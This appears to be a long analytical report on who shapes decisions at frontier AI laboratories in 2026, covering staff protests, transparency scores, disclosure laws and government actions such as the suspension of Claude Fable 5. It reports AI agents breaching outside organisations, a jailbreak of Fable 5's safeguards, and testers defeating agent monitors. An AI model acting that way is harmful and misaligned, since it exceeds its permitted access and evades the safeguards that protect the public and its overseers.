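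Six days after the report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next training run. The report can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed it in October. Inc. Russia notes that OpenAI had also described its own training halts on 18 November. The internal arguments began before the report and may have contributed to both companies' decisions. However, in the explanation quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei mentions security and alignment but not pressure from staff.

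The report got legislators' attention. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Public testimony under oath would be more useful than more anonymous interviews, because legislators could ask who had objected to which decision and how management had replied.

Some people want the companies to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally, which would concentrate decisions further. The proposal might protect the public from misuse, but a few companies would then have the strongest systems to themselves, and fewer outsiders would know what those systems could do. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Mills another objection: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

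### Scarce people with trouble acting together

The effect of all these protests depends on how badly a laboratory needs its researchers. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay from early 2025 by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers may have more power than chief executives. He recalls an expert telling him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model. Competitors are eager to hire these researchers, and training new ones takes years. In 2025, companies offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

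The essay concedes that no single employee may be able to stop a release, that leaders control the budget, and that others will replace people who resign. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers it can't quickly replace and needs 70 of them to build its next model. The project stops if 31 leave together, but a researcher who leaves alone gives up a fortune without stopping it, and it would continue even if 29 others followed her.

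The 2023 letter solved this problem. Everyone could see how many others had signed, and nobody had to leave unless the board refused. Microsoft had offered to employ them all in that case, to do much the same work. Researchers who want to stop a training run have no equivalent offer. If a competitor hires them, they may instead help it develop models faster.

Staff can object only to what they know about. Everyone at OpenAI knew that the board had dismissed Altman, but a laboratory can share worrying test results with only a small team. Anthropic's rule that at least 200 employees must see each unredacted Risk Report makes such secrecy harder. Staff also have leverage because they are hard to replace, which may change if AI systems take over more of the research.

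The Brookings essay suggests giving staff some formal authority, such as an elected representative on the board or a council that executives must consult. Either would let researchers object without having to threaten a mass resignation. One board seat wouldn't give staff a veto, but their representative could learn about a decision before it was final.

### Investors, cloud companies and customers

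Investors were effective in 2023, when they wanted the same thing as the staff. They have had less success in quieting Amodei. Some Anthropic investors wanted him to tone down his warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), which cites The Information. He later published two long essays calling for slower development. Anthropic's prospectus also warned buyers that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce revenue, Tech Trenches notes, and the founders' special share leaves ordinary shareholders little chance of outvoting them.

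Not all investors push for speed. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep the best researchers. Investors who think this way pass the staff's demands on to management because losing the staff would cost them money.

Microsoft's influence in 2023 came mainly from its offer to hire OpenAI's staff, though its computers also mattered because the staff needed them to continue their work. A cloud company without its own research group could not have made the offer as convincingly.

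There is less evidence about customers. Amodei says they sometimes encourage other companies to copy a responsible practice, much as recruits do. Others want less restraint. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an antitrust lawsuit in September 2026 accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The accusation is unproven, but a company's lawyers might now advise against even discussing a joint pause. A laboratory that slows down alone does not run that legal risk.

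A very large customer has more bargaining power than a subscriber, but a company's staff can make a deal harder to reach. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon.

### What the public wants

Most Americans would apparently go further than the laboratories have. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards.

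The 63% figure doesn't separate people who fear advanced AI from people who don't want a data centre nearby. It also doesn't show how long a pause supporters would accept, or whether they would still want one if China continued. A Quinnipiac poll found 86% support for independent safety standards even if they slowed development, so the public seems to agree more on standards than on a pause.

By the end of November, the companies had made only short delays, and Amodei was still asking Congress for a safety law. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made such a law more likely. The new Congress meets in January.

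## Disclosure records: what outsiders know, and when they learn it

Outsiders can't object to the use of a model until they know about it. They learned late of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, so they could only object to something already done. Late disclosure of a failed test or a security incident limits them in the same way.

More people know about a model than decide what happens to it, though. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said its staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of the model's development. In that case, at least, the company kept the model secret from outsiders but not from its staff in general, whereas in *AI 2027* a small inner group also keeps secrets from the rest of the staff.

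### A score for openness

The broadest measure of what AI companies tell the public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group based mainly at Stanford University has published since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can build many products on, and frontier models are the strongest of these. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), gave 13 companies an average of 41 points out of 100.

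The scoring covers 100 items of information about each company and its main model. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and compute; 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 concern its use and effects. A company gets one point for each item it discloses in enough detail. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct the scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

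| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The five laboratories with the most compute (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) averaged 33 points in 2025, below the average for all 13 companies.

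The fall in transparency scores since 2024 looks worse than it was. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* cautions that the 2025 edition was the first to change the criteria. More than half of the items were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. But some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Companies were also less willing to submit reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to do so in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

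Companies disclosed least about the make-up of their training data, with an average of 15% of the items. They disclosed 25% of the items on how people use the models and 26% of those on compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for what went into their models. Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results at launch. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the benchmark questions, information that would help outsiders judge how much to trust a high score.

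Wan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the Index. A score partly reflects the effort a company puts into answering, and companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. OpenAI publishes more than Anthropic on some subjects the Index doesn't cover, such as users' mental health. The researchers are all based in the United States and may have missed ways Chinese companies report to their government.

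The scores mostly describe models already on the market, which is their largest gap as evidence of who controls frontier AI. A company could score well while using a stronger model the public doesn't know about.

### Models that only the staff can use

Once a model is released, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside the company produces none of these signals, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

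Internal versions can also be riskier than the released ones. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems edit company code or start training runs. Staff can keep adjusting such a system without giving it a new version number, so a system tested for safety in March may have changed a good deal by May.

It is uncertain whether companies test these systems as carefully as the ones they sell. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says the systems probably operate under fewer safety constraints, but it calls this account speculative because outsiders could see so little. Anthropic voluntarily published detailed test results for Mythos while the public couldn't buy it, but only after staff had been using it.

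Charnock and colleagues propose that laboratories regularly disclose four kinds of information about the models they use for their own research and operations:

- how much stronger these models are than the public ones, and how much of the company's internal computing they use;
- which tasks they do, and for how long they work without human direction;
- which safeguards apply, and whether anyone has tried to defeat them;
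- who has access, and which uses the company forbids.

One of their questions is what proportion of the changes to a laboratory's training process a human expert reviews. This bears directly on concentration because a very low proportion would suggest that leaders no longer needed many engineers' cooperation to carry out a training run. Outsiders have no regular figures for this at any laboratory. Anthropic has reported that staff found Mythos made them four times as productive on average, but that figure doesn't show how closely anyone checked the work.

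### Mathematics from models nobody else has

Since August 2026, outsiders have learned about some of the strongest unreleased models from the mathematics those models produced. Experts have checked the four most notable results to very different degrees.

| Result | Model | How far others had checked it by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis (August) | An unreleased Claude | Anthropic stressed that this was not a proof of the hypothesis |
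| A version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids (September) | An unreleased OpenAI model | It appears correct, but mathematicians haven't fully vetted it |
| 722 manuscripts on many subjects (October) | The same OpenAI model | Many include proofs that a computer can check; OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors |
| A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis (November) | Claude, version not stated | Several mathematicians have run the computer check; wider review continues |

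The Next Web reported on the manuscripts. Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* describes the August result and the state of the Navier–Stokes proof.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, is probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote on his website that he and Claude had proved it. He published the argument as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He hasn't published a version for people to read, because the machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages, and he admits he hasn't yet mastered all the parts Claude worked out.

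A successful check in Lean is strong evidence, but it doesn't replace human review. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean confirms that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but can't confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Reviewers must also check that the code contains no extra assumptions or unfinished steps. In Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said he had verified the work on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

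International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't specify which version of Claude the mathematician used. People may reasonably suspect that he used an unreleased model, but nobody has established that.

A few people also controlled when the news came out. On the night of Sunday 15 November, Alpöge messaged Amodei about announcing the result. Anthropic's shares began trading that Thursday, and Alpöge published on Friday. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he suggested he had waited for the share launch. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it, and Anthropic declined to comment. The first public investors therefore bought shares without knowing about a result that might have changed their view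 of the company.

Mathematics gives outsiders unusually good evidence about an unreleased model because they can check a proof without access to the model that found it. But a proof shows only a minimum level of ability in one field. To learn whether the model deceives the people supervising it, how well it attacks computer systems or how much of the laboratory's research it now does, outsiders need access to the model or to the company's records.

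### How long the news took

When AI models caused security incidents in 2026, the laboratories sometimes took longer to notice them than to tell the public once they had. The table compares the breach of Hugging Face with the first three incidents Anthropic found in its own evaluations. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Fortune's August coverage of it, and a July report by Anadolu Agency on Anthropic.

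| What the public learned | When it happened | When the laboratory knew | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had broken into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI did not yet know of its role | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | 11–13 July | 20 July | Between 20 and 30 July, from OpenAI | 7–17 days |
| Detailed accounts of the breach | 11–13 July | After 20 July | 26 August, from OpenAI and two outside organisations | 44 days |
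| Anthropic's models had breached three organisations | In evaluations going back to April | Between 20 and 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | Up to about four months |

The delay at OpenAI looks longer if counted from the first warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that its engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July, at least a month later. Nobody could therefore have told the public about the problem in May.

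Hugging Face discovered it had a problem before OpenAI knew it was responsible. This was possible because the damage reached another company, with its own security staff and its own reasons to speak. A serious incident that stayed inside a laboratory would have no outside victim to report it.

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, which Reuters reported in the second week of September. This is the best evidence from 2026 that disclosure has practical value, since OpenAI's admission led a competitor to find problems it had missed for months.

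The numbers also show why a brief inspection could easily fail. Suppose that each of the four incidents appeared in a single transcript and that an auditor read 1,000 of the 141,000 at random. The chance of coming across at least one incident would be:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,000)⁴ ≈ 2.8%

An auditor would do much better with software that searched every transcript, but would need the company to hand over all of them.

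### What outsiders get to see

Laboratories tell outsiders a good deal. Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards with long lists of test results, and Anthropic's Risk Reports discuss dangers from internal use as well as from release. Since its share listing, Anthropic must also tell investors about matters that could affect its business, such as the training delay it disclosed in its prospectus.

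Some outsiders see more than the published documents. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic shared internal material and answered questions for the review. The British and American government testing centres examined unpublished versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and found ways around them. The companies then used these findings to strengthen the safeguards.

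These checks found real problems. But a company had to agree to each one, and it decided what the testers could examine. A company that expects an embarrassing result can decline the next request, or grant it only after the model is in use.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two outside organisations investigate. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their findings the same day OpenAI published its own. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly followed with a brief on 21 September. Within ten weeks of the attack, the public had several accounts of it to compare, more than it has for any decision to train or deploy a model in 2026.

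Leaks and press interviews, such as November's report on employees' fears about unreleased models, are among the few sources that laboratories don't control.

### The case for secrecy

Laboratories have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Google told the Index researchers that exact figures for training compute, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. It also argued that describing training data in detail could help someone poison it by planting material that makes the model misbehave. Anthropic gave a more general reason for 27 of the 100 items, saying that the information was proprietary and that it kept it private to protect its competitive advantage.

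Information about internal use can be even more sensitive. A rival that hears of a new training run months before release gains time to respond. If a laboratory announced that it was moving much of its compute to automated research, others might feel forced to do the same, which would speed up the race that disclosure was meant to slow. Detailed descriptions of monitoring could help an attacker, and perhaps a misaligned model that had read them, avoid it.

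The mere fact that a model exists has commercial value, because competitors that are behind learn from it that a goal is attainable. A laboratory that reveals an unreleased model's abilities therefore gives them valuable information, even if it doesn't explain how it built the model.

Other motives for secrecy deserve less sympathy. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about abilities than risks because high scores attract customers and admitting a risk might lead to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to worry about being criticised for letting models work with little supervision, but that criticism could be something the public needs to hear.

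IBM's score of 95 doesn't settle the argument, because IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million to build, far less than a frontier model, so it had fewer secrets that a leading laboratory would want. The protection of model weights is a more relevant example, since one might expect companies to be most secretive about it. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described their measures against theft well enough to earn the point. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this much detail weakens companies' security little, if at all.

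Charnock and colleagues would give the public summaries and give regulators and trusted testers the details in confidence. Companies could delay publishing some facts, such as which public models an internal one is related to. This proposal answers most of the security objections, but it answers the commercial ones less well, because confidential information sometimes leaks and a short delay may not protect a lead of several months. It would also leave the public relying on a small group of officials and testers to object on its behalf.

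### What companies must reveal by law

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026. According to WXXI News and Mondaq, developer registration under New York's RAISE Act starts in November 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to impose penalties since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the rules.

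The table relies mainly on Kwon and Casper's reading of the rules in January 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | State officials | The EU's AI Office |
| Internal use | A confidential summary of risks every three months | A confidential summary of risks every three months | A general safety framework; a detailed report on the model once it goes on the market |
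| Incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents throughout a model's life |
| Protection for employees who report problems | Yes, for some employees | None in the act | Not compared |

The incident deadlines would have made a modest difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause on 20 July. If the breach counted as a reportable incident and the clock started that day, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July and a 15-day rule by 4 August. OpenAI told the public in July anyway. Neither deadline would have prompted a report of the traffic in May, because OpenAI hadn't yet recognised it as an incident.

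Quarterly summaries are slow for a field where the leading model changes so often. A laboratory could start using a new model just after sending one summary, and a better model might overtake it before the next summary was due. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores with every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

Both state laws explicitly cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper find the wording loose. Neither law defines important terms such as "extensively" or specifies which changes to a model require a new report before the next quarter. In Europe, the detailed report is due when a company puts its model on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may never need one. The developer also judges whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

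Wan and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that signed the full European code, that xAI signed only part of it, and that Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act but can choose another way to show that it does. The code encourages companies to consider publishing what they document but doesn't require it. The act does require companies to publish a summary of their training data, which could improve the Index's weakest scores.

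Regulators of other dangerous technologies get much more information, and get it earlier. American nuclear inspectors work inside power stations with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before testing begins. Officials in California and New York receive a company's summary of its risks, without the underlying test data or any independent way to verify it. If a summary left out an important model, the officials would probably learn of it only from an employee. Of the two state laws, only California's protects employees who come forward.

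## Records of government action: what states have decided for the laboratories

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. There is no public record of a board, trust or safety committee stopping a model that year, so a state can evidently overrule a laboratory's leaders where their own colleagues haven't. How many more people then share the decision depends on how the state intervenes. A secret order may add only a few officials to a few executives. A statute with courts, published reasons and appeals also involves legislators, judges and anyone who can read the reasons and object.

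### Fable 5 disappears

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the general public, with smaller AI systems called classifiers blocking requests that might help a cyberattacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made the classifiers refuse many harmless requests too, so that somebody who got past them would still not be close to anything dangerous.

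In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had notified officials of the launch several times and that they hadn't objected. American and British government testers had also helped look for ways around the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

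On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and other senior officials. At least five other companies, which Axios didn't name, also called officials that night or the next morning.

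The rest happened on Friday 12 June, in Eastern time:

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, an official said. They failed.
- At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government telephoned to give the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a national security threat but gave no details.
- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, addressed to Amodei.
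- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

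The government made Fable 5 unavailable for about 18 days, more than a third of the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically stays in first place.

Other countries had no say in the decision. The British MP Al Carns pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had already been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it.

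### Who was being unreasonable?

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. The company did not think this was a good reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new frontier releases.

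The two accounts of Friday conflict less than they seem to. Officials could have spent hours asking for a withdrawal without explaining the threat, and Amodei could have refused because they hadn't explained it.

On the technical question, Anthropic's case is much better documented than the government's. The company later tried the same tasks on weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report, and the government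 published nothing that outsiders could compare with the test results or the report.

An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the few flaws that Amazon's researchers found were irrelevant. Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated the public from the abilities of Mythos, and somebody had got past them. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, so it was reasonable to worry about a minor bypass three days after launch. It is more doubtful that the bypass justified a worldwide shutdown by nightfall, especially since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed, by Anthropic's account, that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

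### Amazon's part

Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor. IBTimes UK puts its commitment at $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial milestones, and says Anthropic has promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon also competes with Anthropic for business customers. It therefore stood to lose from a ban as an investor and supplier, and possibly to gain as a rival, so its motive is hard to guess. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon may not have acted on its own initiative. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

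Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told legislators that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

Even on Kessler's account, the sequence of events is evidence about who has influence over a laboratory. Amazon has no known right to block an Anthropic release, but it had researchers who could test the model within days and a chief executive whose calls the Treasury secretary would take. The model was offline about a day later. A small start-up with the same findings would probably have submitted them through a web form.

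### A private letter

The government didn't publish its order, its reasons or the legal basis, as Just Security noted at the time. Lawyers had to work out from press reports what authority Lutnick had used. Most settled on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Lawfare explains how that law might reach a chatbot:

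1. The regulations cover technology as well as physical goods.
2. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
3. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. It doesn't have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments first.

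The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this case the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The second step is the doubtful one. People who use Fable 5 receive its answers, not its weights, so it isn't obvious that anyone has exported the model to them. One possibility, discussed in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is that the answers are the controlled technology, since the company plainly does release those. But the letter named the two models, not any particular answers, and the answers it would have prevented didn't exist yet. The export control bureau had previously said that potential access alone isn't a release.

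Lawfare was less critical and considered the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face. No court had to choose between these readings, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway, because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency in court.

Members of Congress were in much the same position as the lawyers. On 18 June, six days after the models went offline, a group of House members wrote to Lutnick about "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

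### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, after several virtual meetings, according to News Times (2026). Investors and technology executives added to the pressure to settle by warning that the freeze was giving Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*.

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. He attached a list of organisations that could use the model without a licence, which meant that a cabinet member was now approving a company's customers by name. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model without a licence.

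He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying in the announcement that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute requires a company to get approval for a new model.

Anthropic had made one technical change, a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own staff working beside the testers. It further promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government research. Fortune (2026) interpreted the announcement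 as an effort to prevent another forced delay.

Anthropic may have made other promises. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick, in his final letter, reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep "its commitments", which he did not disclose. He sent the letter to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders and its chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei. Spencer Fane takes this as a sign that the two sides had bypassed Amodei in the negotiations, after months of quarrels between him and the administration.

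Press reports and official statements name few of the people involved in the government and at the two companies: Jassy, Bessent, Lutnick, Sacks, Kessler, Amodei and Brown. Many others took part, including Amazon's researchers and technical staff on both sides. But the decisions to remove the model and later restore it seem to have rested with a few senior officials, who answered to the president and gave the public almost no reasons. The directive is strong evidence that laboratory heads do not have the last word, but it does little to show that many people share in these decisions.

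It may also have changed decisions that nobody will report. One person told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and predicted that companies would no longer defy the White House. The administration official said that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the government. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said only that it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default.

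### When does a jailbreak justify a recall?

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

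Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first of these criteria, since every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. It would also have scored low on the second if Anthropic is right that the technique was narrow. It might have scored high on the third, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. A shared scale like this would at least have given Amodei and Lutnick specific points to debate.

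It would also mean that the companies had written the test officials use to decide whether to recall the companies' products. Anthropic has invited other developers to join and says that law should eventually set the rules.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic clashed with the Trump administration in 2025 over limits on using Claude for surveillance. Its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of the model began in January 2026. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

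When negotiations failed, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let the government bar its contractors from using the company's products. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that he made the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing the result publicly. Anthropic also lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million, and OpenAI hurried to reach its own agreement with the Pentagon, reportedly without the limits Anthropic had wanted.

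Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) sets out both rulings:

- In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled against the first designation. She found that it was invalid under the statute and also unconstitutional, because the government was retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.
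- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second by two votes to one. It found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations.

Much of the second case depended on a sentence in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which describes the danger as someone who may sabotage a product, maliciously add a function to it, extract data from it, "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation, like the other acts listed, has to be malicious, and that Hegseth had never found any malice. The majority disagreed, holding it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges also gave weight to evidence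 that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and to the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a supporting brief, arguing that no company could promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Full rehearings are rare, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured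 the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force, and the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

Far more people took part in this dispute than in the Fable 5 case. Four judges have given their reasons in public, one of them in dissent, and seventeen former officials have told a court that the government's action was wrong. A future company in Anthropic's position can read all of this. But the courts have taken nine months so far, and Anthropic has been shut out of most defence work throughout. The Fable 5 case ended in less than three weeks, with nothing settled.

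The Pentagon also failed to get what it originally wanted, because Anthropic accepted the loss of the business and kept its two restrictions. A government can punish a laboratory severely without changing the decision it objected to, as long as the laboratory has other customers. The Fable 5 letter worked because it threatened access to nearly all customers.

### The secret review framework

On 2 June, a week before the Fable 5 launch, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security. The order led to a voluntary process in which the government reviews powerful models before their public release. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework for these reviews by its internal deadline of 1 August, then showed it to selected technology companies but did not publish it.

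More than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish its criteria for judging AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. The organisations argued that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories, which have seen the criteria, over smaller and open-source developers, which mostly haven't.

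It may make sense to hide some of the tests, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them. But that would be a reason to keep the questions from everyone, and showing the framework only to the companies with the most to gain from it does nearly the opposite.

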